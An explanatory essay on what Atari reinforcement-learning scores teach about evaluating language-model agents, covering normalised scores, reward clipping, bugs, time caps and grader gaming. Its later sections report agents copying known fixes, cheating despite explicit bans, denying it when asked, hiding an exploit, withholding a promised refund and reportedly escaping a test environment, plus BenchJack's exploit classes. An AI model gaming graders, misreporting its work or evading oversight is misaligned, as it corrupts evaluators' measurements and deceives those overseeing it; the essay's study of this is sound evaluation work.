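# What Atari scores teach about evaluating language-model agents

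## What an Atari score and an agent's success rate measure

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually adjusts itself to collect more reward. To compare learning methods, researchers need shared environments. For about a decade from 2013, the most prominent were video games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. Researchers with a new method reported its scores on dozens of these games, and readers judged the method largely by those scores.

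Much of the attention has since moved to agents that combine a large language model, like the ones behind chatbots, with software that lets it run commands, edit files or browse the web. Developers compare these agents by the share of a set of tasks that each completes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such benchmarks as the de facto yardstick for the most advanced AI, and says people consult them when choosing, investing in and deploying models. Atari researchers spent years finding out how game scores could mislead. Whether any of their findings apply to success rates depends on how each number is produced, and the two are produced quite differently.

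### The Arcade Learning Environment

Researchers tested agents on Atari games through one piece of software, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2013). The ALE is built around an emulator, a program that imitates the old console on a modern computer, and it lets another program, the agent, play the games. At each step, the agent receives the screen as an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high and chooses one of 18 actions: the joystick in one of eight directions or at rest, with or without the button. The ALE then returns the next image and a reward, which is normally the change in the player's score since the previous step. For example, a dot in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 10 points, so the agent receives a reward of 10 when it eats a dot and 0 when it eats nothing.

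The agent isn't told the rules, so it has to learn from the images and rewards alone to eat dots and avoid most ghosts.

One play of a game, from its start to game over or to a time cap, is an episode. The agent's score is the plain sum of the rewards it collects in that episode:

score = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

where R_t is the reward at step t and T is the last step. In Ms. Pac-Man this is just the number on the screen when the game ends.

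The score is a natural measure, but the people who knew the ALE best were wary of it. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) surveyed how researchers used the ALE, found that testing rules varied so much that many published scores weren't comparable, and proposed common rules. It also showed that an agent could do well on some games by memorising a sequence of moves, and introduced a version of the ALE that prevents this. Machado and colleagues warned that the score is "not necessarily an indicator of AI progress", since an agent can score many points while ignoring what a human player would consider the aim of the game. TheyKept using the score because other researchers used it.

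Researchers used many games to test whether a method was general. A program may play one game well only because its author knew that game. AI researchers wrote none of the roughly 60 games in the standard suite, so nobody could have designed the games to suit a favourite method. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which proposed a new neural network design, describes the usual challenge, in which a single algorithm and network design has to learn 57 games from only pixels and rewards, with the same settings for every game.

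Although the agent's design is the same for every game, researchers train a separate copy on each one, so a copy trained on Pong has learned nothing about Ms. Pac-Man. Deep Q-Network (DQN), the DeepMind method that made the ALE famous by reaching human level on more than half of the games, trained for 200 million frames on each of 49 games. At 60 frames per second, that is about 38 days of non-stop play per game. Daley and Amato (2021), in *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware*, put the total at 9.8 billion frames, or roughly 5.2 years of play.

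Most experiments also place a layer of processing between the ALE and the agent. Machado and colleagues describe its common parts. Frame skipping repeats each action for several frames, usually four or five, so that the agent makes fewer decisions. Frame pooling merges two successive images, because the console drew some objects only on every other frame and they would otherwise flicker. Frame stacking gives the agent the last few images together, so it can see which way a ball is moving. An agent's score depends on this processing, even though it is not part of the game or, strictly speaking, the learning algorithm.

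### The human-normalised score

Raw scores from different Atari games can't be meaningfully averaged because the games use different scales. The best possible score in Pong is 21, while the human player researchers commonly use for comparison averaged 42,054.7 in the submarine game Seaquest. An average of raw scores would mostly reflect Seaquest and a few other high-scoring games, and Pong would barely affect it.

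Bellemare and colleagues had already given the general remedy: subtract a low reference score from the agent's, then divide by the distance between the low reference and a high one. In the version that became standard, the low reference is random play and the high one is a human:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play thus comes out at 0% and the reference human at 100%.

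An agent by Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde makes a convenient case. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) they extended the rules that Machado and colleagues had proposed, chiefly by lifting the cap on the length of an episode. They also swapped the usual human reference for world records, against which the best agents of the day looked weak. Their own agent, Rainbow-IQN, scored 6,090.74 on Ms. Pac-Man. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) lists random play on that game at 307.3 and the human at 6,951.6. So:

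(6,090.74 − 307.3) / (6,951.6 − 307.3) = 5,783.44 / 6,644.3 ≈ 0.87

The agent's score of 87% means that its points total is 87% of the way from a random player's score to the reference human's. It does not mean that the agent has finished 87% of the game or has 87% of the human's skill, because the last thousand points may be far harder to win than the first.

Scores can also go above 100% or below 0%. When Toromanoff and colleagues had ten copies of the agent play at once and pool their experience, it had about six times as much play to learn from and scored 9,901, or 144%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues) describes an agent trained entirely inside a neural network's imitation of Ms. Pac-Man. It scored 60 points in the real game, or about −4%, which is worse than pressing buttons at random. That paper dates from July 2026, so the scale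 is still in use.

Papers usually count a game as "human level" once the agent reaches 100%. *Dueling Network Architectures* reports human-level play on 42 of 57 games in this sense. The claim depends on the human score in the denominator, which can differ between papers. Lu and colleagues use the same 6,951.6 for Ms. Pac-Man and credit it to Mnih and colleagues, who published the best-known DQN results in 2015. But where Daley and Amato reprint those results, the human score is 15,693. With that number in the formula, Rainbow-IQN drops from 87% to 38%, and the ten-copy version drops from well above human level (144%) to well below it (62%), even though the agents themselves have not changed.

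### One task in an agent benchmark

Wang and colleagues describe SWE-bench ("SWE" is short for software engineering) as arguably the most widely cited coding benchmark for agents. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store their projects' code and users report faults, or "issues". In each task, the agent has to fix one of these faults.

Suppose users of a calendar program report that it crashes on 29 February. The benchmark's makers take the version of the code from just before the program's developers fixed the crash and put it in a container, an isolated software environment that testers can start afresh for each attempt. The agent gets the text of the report and a request to fix the problem.

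A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file on its own. Testers therefore run it inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory, instructions and limits. The harness sends the model the report and a list of the tools it may use. If the model writes a command to search the code for "February", the harness runs the command in the container and sends back the output. The model reads this and writes its next command, perhaps to open a file that may contain the bug. This exchange can last for a few rounds or for hundreds. If the record grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness may shorten or summarise it. The harness also enforces limits on the attempt, which may be on the number of steps, the time or the money spent.

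The agent finishes by submitting a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. A grader then decides whether the agent has passed. The grader can be a program, a test suite or a judging model, and in SWE-bench it is a test suite. The evaluation software applies the patch in a container and runs the project's tests. Some of these tests failed on the broken code and should now pass, such as one that checks that the calendar opens on 29 February. Others passed before and should still pass, such as one that checks that it opens on 1 March. The task counts as solved only if all of these tests pass. An agent that finds the fault and repairs most of it but leaves one test failing therefore gets the same result as an agent that does nothing.

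The success rate is the share of tasks that the agent passes:

success rate = tasks passed / tasks in the benchmark

An agent that passes 370 of a benchmark's 500 tasks has a success rate of 74%. SWE-bench calls this the resolve rate. Benchmarks for browsing the web or operating a desktop computer may use different tasks or graders, but they calculate the rate the same way. Some graders compare the agent's final answer with a stored one, and others are language models that judge the answer.

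### What corresponds to what

Several parts of the two tests match well enough for experience with one to bear on the other.

| Atari test | Agent benchmark | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Task | Close |
| Emulator | Container | Close |
| Time cap on an episode | Limits on steps, time or money | Close |
| Frame skipping, pooling and stacking | Harness | Partial: the harness decides far more about what the agent can do |
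| The game's own points counter | Grader | Partial: the counter runs throughout play, and the grader normally gives one verdict at the end |
| Random play and a reference human | Nothing in the formula | None: some benchmarks report a human result, but the success rate does not depend on it |
| Nothing | Written instructions | None |
| Training on the game under test | Mostly nothing | None, with exceptions |

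An Atari agent gets no instructions, so the points define its task. A language model gets a plain description of what somebody wants, and in a normal attempt it does not see the grader's verdict until it has finished. So an Atari agent that collects points in a silly way is doing exactly what its training rewarded, while a language model that passes in a silly way has departed from instructions it could read. Something else must explain that departure, perhaps the model's earlier training.

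The percentages also measure different things. Ms. Pac-Man has no pass mark, and its percentage compares the agent's score with a human's, so an agent can reach 144% or more. A success rate is the share of tasks the agent passed, without any comparison to humans, so it can't exceed 100%. It also leaves out how close the agent came on the tasks it failed. When an Atari agent improves from 3,000 points to 4,000, the gain appears in its score, but a repair agent that gets closer to fixing a fault has the same success rate until the last test passes.

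The largest difference is in the training. Atari researchers usually trained an agent on the same game, and the same points, that they then reported. Often there was no separate test. Machado and colleagues recommend reporting the average score over the last episodes of training, and Toromanoff and colleagues do this with 100 consecutive episodes after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. This may look like cheating to readers from other fields of machine learning, where the usual rule is to test on material that the program has not seen. Bellemare and colleagues tuned the settings of their learning algorithms, such as how large a correction to make after each mistake, on 5 games and tested them on 50 others. But only the settings carried over, and the agent still learned each of the 50 games by playing it.

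This was reasonable, given what they wanted to know. An Atari score was meant to measure how well a method learns a game from a given amount of play, and the only way to find out is to let it learn. (Even here the training signal and the published score were not quite identical. DQN and many later agents registered only whether the score had gone up or down, so that a gain of 10 points counted the same as a gain of 1,000. They also gave less weight to points that lay further in the future, while the published score counts every point in full.)

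A language model has usually had most of its training before a benchmark begins. Its developers have trained it on a large body of text and then on conversations and tasks, and in an ordinary test its parameters stay fixed from the first task to the last. The success rate therefore measures how well the trained model performs inside a particular harness. It is only weak evidence of how well the developers' training method learns.

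Developers also use reinforcement learning on automatically graded programming tasks, some of which closely resemble those in public benchmarks. A model trained on such tasks is closer to the Atari agent than the table suggests. Outsiders seldom know how much closer, because developers rarely publish their training tasks in full.

### When an Atari failure recurs

Atari scores and agent success rates partly match in many ways, so similarities between them are easy to find and prove little. We can conclude that an Atari failure recurs in agent benchmarks only if the condition that caused it also holds there and someone has observed its effect there. If the condition holds but nobody has observed the effect, the Atari experience is a good reason to look for it but doesn't show that it occurs.

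Toromanoff and colleagues found an emulator fault that distorts scores in the game Asterix. The points counter rolls over to zero at one million, and the ALE then gives the agent a reward of minus one million. One of their agents was playing almost perfectly, but its scores climbed to a million and then jumped between zero and a million. A weaker agent could easily have received a higher published score.

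A repair agent can also lose credit it deserves, because if one of the project's tests is wrong, the grader will fail a correct patch. But the Atari fault comes from a counter that runs out of digits. A pass-or-fail grader adds up no points within a task, so it has no counter to roll over, and by the rule above the Atari fault does not recur.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedy depends on the cause. Toromanoff and colleagues advise researchers to watch for enormous negative rewards and ignore them. That addresses the problem in Asterix, but it would not help with a mistake in a test suite, which somebody has to find by reading the tests.

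## Scoring without doing the task: reward loops and gamed graders

People use "reward hacking" for any high score or pass that an agent gets without doing what the task's designers had in mind. The term covers three behaviors with different causes. In a reward loop, the agent repeatedly collects small rewards that the designers intended but never continues with the rest of the task. In a bug exploit, the agent gets points that nobody intended because the game or other environment malfunctions. In grader gaming, the agent passes without doing the work, either by submitting something the grader will accept or by altering the verdict.

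The Atari cases are loops and bugs. Nearly all the cases among language-model agents are gamed graders.

### Loops and clipped rewards

In Bank Heist the player drives a getaway car around a series of towns and robs banks. A bonus reappears whenever the player changes level, and Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent had learned to take the same bonus repeatedly until the game timed out. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

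Nothing malfunctioned here, and the game's designers meant all those points to be available. The agent also finished with a poor score, because it never reached anything more valuable. The loop therefore didn't mislead readers of the results, who could correctly conclude from the low score alone that the agent was bad at Bank Heist.

Why would a program built to maximise points settle for a loop that yields so few? Part of the answer is reward clipping. To cope with games whose rewards differ greatly in size, DQN and many later agents cut every reward down to the range from −1 to 1 during training:

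clipped reward = max(−1, min(1, reward))

The other part is the lower weight that these agents give to later rewards, usually a factor of 0.99 for every decision that lies between the agent and the reward. Take an invented game in which a bonus of 10 points reappears every 50 decisions, while a prize of 1,000 points lies 100 decisions away. Without clipping, the two are worth:

bonus forever: 10 × (0.99⁵⁰ + 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.99¹⁵⁰ + …) ≈ 15

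prize: 1,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 366

Without clipping, an agent that had found both the loop and the prize would go for the prize. With clipping, the bonus and the prize each count as 1, so the loop is worth about 1.53 and the prize about 0.37. The loop is now worth about four times as much as the prize, although the points in the game are unchanged.

The agent also has to find the larger reward, and Toromanoff and colleagues attribute much of the problem to its failure to do so. In Kangaroo, their agent collected the easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next one. They suspect that clipping made this worse, since reaching a new level would have earned the agent no more than another easy reward.

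In Bowling, reward clipping taught the agent to avoid strikes and spares and to knock down pins one at a time. A perfect game brings a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, the same as the reward for knocking down one pin. Two single pins therefore count for twice as much in training as a perfect game. This failure belongs in the same class as endless reward loops, even though Bowling ends after a fixed number of frames, because the agent collects small, legitimate rewards and passes up the large one. The fault lies in the training signal that researchers chose, not in the game. Toromanoff and colleagues suggest replacing clipping with methods that compress or rescale rewards, so that a reward of 300 still counts for more than a reward of 1.

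### A bug in Q*bert

The best-known exploited bug on Atari is in Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colour and moves on to a new level after changing them all. *Back to Basics* (2018), by Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, describes an agent that completed the first level and then hopped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game did not move on to the next level. Instead the cubes started to blink and the score rose rapidly, by close to a million points before time ran out.

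This time the score was misleading. The agent had mostly found a bug in a program from the early 1980s, but a reader of the results table would have thought it was a brilliant Q*bert player. Anyone who watched it play, though, could see within a minute that something was odd.

### What pass-or-fail grading changes

A reward loop requires rewards that add up, but a benchmark like SWE-bench grades each task pass or fail and counts a pass only once. An agent that makes the same small improvement forty times gets nothing for it and uses up time it needed for the rest of the task, until a limit stops it.

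Some agent benchmarks do add up rewards, though. In the second version of Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, the agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had set a record on the benchmark, and that during the run the model had promised a customer a refund and then not paid it. Withholding a refund saves only a few dollars, but an agent can do it with every complaint, and the savings raise the final balance just as profit from sales does. The Atari loops also came from small rewards that an agent could collect repeatedly without doing the task. The effect was milder here than in Bank Heist, because this agent still ran the business and earned most of its money that way.

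Bugs are harder to rule out. The software in a container can malfunction just as a game can, but with pass-or-fail grading a malfunction only helps the agent if it leads the grader to record a pass, so in practice most bugs are a way of gaming the grader. The same is true of a copy of the correct answer left in the container by mistake, because reading it doesn't raise the agent's score until the agent submits the answer and the grader accepts it.

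### What an agent could exploit

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues used BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark, to find out how many benchmarks let an agent score without doing the task. BenchJack works out how a benchmark runs and grades its tasks, scans the design for known kinds of flaw, then builds an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure to see what it scores. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model under test.

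They ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks, and on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, it got near-perfect scores without solving a single task. On AgentBench, the exception, it stayed below 90%. It listed 219 separate flaws, which fall into eight classes:

| Class of flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can change things the grader relies on |
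| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution while it works |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs or interprets material that the agent wrote |
| Prompt injection | Text in the agent's answer can sway a judging model |
| Weak string matching | The grader accepts an answer because it contains the right words |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
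| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task does not need |

The count of 219 flaws is less informative than it looks, because some are harmless on their own and most affect either one task or every task in the benchmark. A benchmark with thirty flaws that each affect one task could be more reliable than a benchmark with a single flaw that affects every task.

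Unlike an ordinary agent, BenchJack was also told to get the highest score without doing the tasks, and it could study the benchmark's code beforehand. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a study by Zhong, Segal and colleagues in which an attacker given only the task description could hack 16% of 1,968 tasks in five benchmarks. BenchJack's result of nearly 100% came from a different set of ten benchmarks, so the two results aren't exactly comparable, but the gap suggests that studying the code helped it a lot.

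Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the flaws. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired benchmarks again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of them, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still easy to exploit. Their basic designs had flaws that are hard to patch, such as running the agent and the grader together. On the four benchmarks with sounder designs (AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro), the researchers repeated the cycle of attack and repair. Within three rounds, the share of hackable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though a better attacker might still find exploits that BenchJack missed.

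### What agents did

None of this shows how often agents game graders when nobody asks them to. Measuring that requires reading the logs of real test runs. Several groups have done so and found rates from under 1% to over 70%.

Estimates of how often agents cheat differ most on the Cybench benchmark. Its tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. In late 2025 CAISI, a centre at the US standards agency NIST, reported cheating in about 0.3% of its Cybench logs. In April 2026 Stein, Brown and colleagues found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. Three months later, in *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) reported it in 37.1% of passes. They work for Dreadnode, which sells a platform for testing AI agents in security work, so an alarming result could help its business.

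Kouremetis and colleagues gave 22 models one attempt each at 23 challenges, with web search available and no instructions about cheating. That makes 506 attempts. The agents passed 210 of them, and in 78 of those passes they had also cheated in some way, mostly by searching the web for published solutions. They cheated in 89 failed attempts too, which brings the total to 167. The same runs therefore support at least three "cheating rates":

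- 78 / 210 = 37.1% of passes
- 78 / 506 = 15.4% of attempts, if only successful cheating counts
- 167 / 506 = 33.0% of attempts, if failed cheating counts as well

The 0.3% is a share of all logs, so it should be compared with the 15.4% or the 33.0%. The 3.4% and the 37.1% are both shares of successful runs, so different denominators don't explain the tenfold gap between them. The set-up may explain some of it, since Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may have included instructions that discouraged cheating. Their definition also contributes, because they counted a search as cheating if the query named the competition or the challenge, whether or not it turned up a solution.

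Other auditors would not count some of those agents as cheating. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces guidance for a judging model, partly written by the testing company Artificial Analysis, that includes the rule "Judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." An agent that looks for a published solution, finds nothing and then solves the challenge itself would pass under that rule, even though it has cheated by Dreadnode's definition.

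In Dreadnode's evaluation, the agents passed 41.5% of the challenges but "solved" only 26.1%, where solving means passing without any sign of cheating. The lower figure probably understates what the agents could do. When Kouremetis and colleagues added an instruction to solve the challenge legitimately, the solve rate rose to 36.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges without the instruction, 11 of them with cheating, and 20 with the instruction, all clean. Each model had only one attempt per challenge, and chance alone can move its total by about four, but that is too little to explain a rise from 8 clean passes to 20. Opus 4.8 could evidently do most of the challenges it had cheated on.

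The same pattern appeared on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding tool. An auditing model read 731 runs by Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without seeing whether they had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, Opus retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. It usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in project history left in the container.

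Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. The score fell 14 points, from 87.1% to 73.0%. If Opus had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose fixes it had retrieved, the score would have fallen about 55 points (63% of 87.1). Ignoring random variation between runs, the model could solve around three-quarters of those tasks without the answer.

So a high rate of retrieval doesn't mean that most of the score is fake. Retrieval can still badly distort comparisons between models, because some models retrieve far more than others. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points under the ordinary rules but by only 6.0 under the strict ones, so more than half of the apparent progress came from access to the answers. Jain also reports that Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost even more than Opus on SWE-bench Pro, falling from 74.7%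 to 54.0%. That counts against any suspicion that Cursor was talking down Anthropic, a competitor.

### Newer models and other tests

Luo and colleagues work for Scale AI, which makes SWE-bench Pro, so they have a stake in the benchmark's reputation, but their results reflect poorly on it. They audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks, using a stricter definition of hacking than most. They call a pass "unearned" if the work doesn't really meet the task. To call it a violation, they also require evidence that the agent knowingly used a particular way around the task and that this bore on the grade.

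One agent, for instance, had to add tests to an existing file. It wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, and it passed because the grader didn't check which file they were in. The pass was unearned, but the agent wasn't hacking. Rates that count such cases together with deliberate copying attribute the benchmark's mistakes to the model.

On SWE-bench Pro, the violation rate for Anthropic's models rose from 24% of tasks with Opus 4.7 to 73% with Fable 5, then fell to 11% with Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% with GPT-5.1 to 68% with GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero with GPT-6 Astra. These rates cover only tasks that all the models in a comparison passed, and they count a task if even one run had a violation, so they are higher than per-run rates would be.

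The decline could partly reflect which tasks are counted. A model that stops cheating on a task it can't otherwise do will fail it, and failed tasks are left out of the count. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the models on only the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 had also passed. Fable 5's cheating rate on those was still 67%, against 11% for Fable 5.1, so the drop is real. They don't credit it to better training, because they hadn't kept internet access and project history the same for every model, and those differences could explain part of the drop.

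In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published two figures that show how much the rate of reward hacking depends on the choice of tasks. Luo and colleagues report them as 30.4% of OpenAI o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, and 0.7% on HCAST, a more general set. METR suggested that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the agents could see the scoring function. The larger figure tends to be cited alone. Wang and colleagues, for example, cite METR for hacking in "more than 30% of evaluation runs" and don't mention HCAST.

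The most recent figures are from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which fits the sharp drop on SWE-bench Pro.

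Gray Swan's rate, however, covers more than gamed graders. In one of its scenarios, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage and deleted a file that another team was still using. That's bad behaviour, but it wouldn't inflate a success rate. The denominator also includes failed runs. A model with a rate of 8% could therefore have a success rate inflated by much more than that, or not inflated at all. Gray Swan sells AI security services, so it has an interest in showing that models differ in safety. It keeps its test items private, which keeps them out of training data but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

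### How far the Atari comparison goes

This seems similar to the Atari failure. In both cases, researchers trained a system to raise a score that stood for something else, and the system found a way to raise the score without improving what it stood for.

Poolside, a company that develops coding models, was training one by reinforcement learning when its score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, explain that they became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump. The model had been looking up the reference solutions in the project history. As with Q*bert, training had led an agent to a source of reward that the task's designers never intended, though here other people had reported the leak the year before.

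A habit learned in training may also explain why models game graders in ordinary tests, where they have instructions to read and no reward to collect. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what a grader would prefer, over what the user or developer intended.

An Atari agent had only 18 joystick actions. The points counter was inside the emulator, so the agent could change it only by playing, and nothing on the screen indicated that it was in a test. A language-model agent can run commands, sometimes on the same machine as the grader, and can often work out what situation it is in. In an example from Jain, an agent tried to reproduce a fault that users had reported in 2019, but couldn't because the container held a later version of the program without the fault. The agent concluded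 that somebody had already solved the problem and went looking for the fix.

Some models also break rules they have evidently understood. Kouremetis and colleagues found seven cases in which a model given Dreadnode's strictest instructions mentioned the ban on cheating and then cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on a model that used an exploit and then deleted it to avoid detection.

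This makes the problem harder to spot than it was on Atari, where blinking cubes and a score near a million made the Q*bert agent's exploit obvious. When an agent copies the developers' own fix, the patch itself is good work, and only the log shows that the agent didn't write it.

If a failure recurs only where its cause does, reward loops have not recurred in pass-or-fail benchmarks, but the Q*bert failure has, in cases like Poolside's. An agent that alters its own grade or looks up the answer has no precedent on Atari, and the Atari remedies do little to prevent it. Better-scaled rewards, for example, would not stop an agent from using a solution left in a container.

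### Instructions, isolation, logs and better graders

Evaluators have some remedies that Atari researchers lacked, such as telling a language model not to cheat. In Dreadnode's tests, a short instruction cut the share of attempts with cheating from 33.0% to 18.6%, and a longer one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure cut it to 8.5%. Searching the web for solutions became much rarer, but the number of attempts that involved probing the test set-up rose from 15 to 20. Results elsewhere are mixed. The agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) rarely hacked once their instructions ruled it out. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that a prompt about validity lowered the hacking rate by only about 6 percentage points, from a baseline above 50%.

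Isolation is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Cursor's strict rules left far less for an agent to find. Still, it's easy to miss something. Luo and colleagues closed off the recorded route to a hidden test in one task and confirmed that the old exploit no longer worked. But a readable copy remained elsewhere in the container, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. They now recommend both replaying the old exploit and running fresh agents after every repair.

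An agent may also look for answers outside its test environment. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

Isolating agents from the internet also has drawbacks. Adams and colleagues point out that some tasks can't be done offline, such as one that starts with downloading a video, and that people who use these agents want them to search the web. They also describe an agent that looked up a published solution to a similar but smaller problem and took inspiration from it. Programmers do this every day, so a benchmark that forbids it doesn't measure programming as it is ordinarily done.

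The remaining option is to read the logs, which AISI does by hand for all its published capability evaluations. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, to the best of AISI's knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those results. Few evaluators could do the same at scale. *Aligning Autoresearch* collected 169 hacked runs, many of them with hacks that the researchers had inserted. The median log is over a million characters long and contains 264 commands, one of which is a hack. Judging models can read that much text, but the one that Kouremetis and colleagues used tended to miss cheating in logs of more than 100 messages, so they added an automatic search for suspicious patterns and a human reviewer.

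*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) puts known shortcuts into its tasks so that software can detect with certainty when an agent takes one. This gives a clean measure of how often a model cheats when it has the chance, but it can't correct the scores of benchmarks that have unknown shortcuts.

Many published scores have had no such check. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of the seven developers in their study. Four of the developers evaluate cybersecurity skills, and none of those four reports auditing the results for cheating. Anthropic removed cheated attempts from the software-engineering scores in its Claude Opus 4.7 report, but didn't apply the same check to the cybersecurity scores.

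Graders closer to the real goal would help with a different part of the problem. In October 2026 the company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark that grades an agent's change by whether the project's maintainer would merge it. That is much closer to what a user wants than passing tests, and it should catch careless or incomplete work that the tests miss. It wouldn't necessarily catch a copied fix, because the agent may have retrieved the patch that a maintainer already merged. Such a grader still needs isolation or log review to show whether the agent did the work.

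## Limits on time, steps and money

A task's horizon is the time or number of steps an agent needs to complete it. A test truncates the horizon when it covers only part of that length. Usually this happens because testers cap every attempt at, say, 30 minutes, but a test with no cap can have the same defect if it contains only short tasks. Testers can raise a cap whenever they can afford to, but to fix a test made of short tasks, they have to write longer ones and find out how long people need for them.

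### How a cap changes an Atari score

An Atari game usually ends when the player runs out of lives, so a player who never dies could go on for days. Researchers therefore limit the length of each episode, but their limits differ. Toromanoff and colleagues found that most of the recent papers allowed 30 minutes of play per episode, while Machado and colleagues had allowed five.

The time limit matters most in easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where a good agent never dies and its score grows roughly in proportion to its playing time. The same agent therefore gets about six times as many points in 30 minutes as in five. The best published score on Atlantis was 2,311,815 points, for an agent trained with the PPO algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues consider this score almost certainly wrong, because it seems impossible to collect that many points in 30 minutes.

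A cap also produces ties. In Atlantis and Video Pinball, three of the best agents of the time had almost identical published scores. All three had played until the cap and collected about as many points as possible in 30 minutes, so the small differences between their scores came from minor variation rather than a better algorithm. This problem gets worse as agents improve, because they reach the cap in more games.

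To measure the effect, Toromanoff and colleagues scored the same agents after five minutes, after 30 minutes and with no limit. One agent was Rainbow, which combines six improvements to DQN, and the other was their own Rainbow-IQN. They rescaled the scores so that 100% is the world record for each game instead of an ordinary player's result:

| Cap on an episode | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
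|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| None | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Rainbow-IQN scores higher than Rainbow at every time cap. But Rainbow's median without a cap (2.83%) is slightly higher than Rainbow-IQN's with a 30-minute cap (2.81%), so someone who took those two numbers from different papers would wrongly conclude that Rainbow is the better agent.

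The time cap has little effect on the median, presumably because in most games these agents die long before reaching it. It affects the mean much more because the mean includes the few games in which an agent can keep collecting points forever. Even when they remove the time cap, Toromanoff and colleagues cap scores in such games at 200% of the record so that these games don't dominate the mean.

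Rainbow beat the world record in three games with no time limit, in one game with a 30-minute limit, and in none with a five-minute limit. People typically played for several hours to set these records, so a 30-minute limit can put a record out of reach even for an excellent agent. A short limit can also hide differences between agents. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN learned to survive indefinitely in all five of its training runs, while Rainbow never did. If both agents survive until the time limit, readers can't tell from the results that one would have died soon afterwards.

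### Stopping when nothing happens

Bellemare and colleagues included the cap in the ALE because a small number of games might otherwise never end. In Tennis, for example, an agent that plays at random loses far more points than it wins, so it learns that it is safest not to serve, and the match never ends. Toromanoff and colleagues reply that agents learn to do nothing in such games even with a cap, so the cap distorts all the other games without solving the problem.

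Lifting the cap also exposed an emulator fault that regularly froze BattleZone. One frozen game was enough to spoil a whole training run, because the agent could press buttons for more than 20 hours without earning a point or ending the game.

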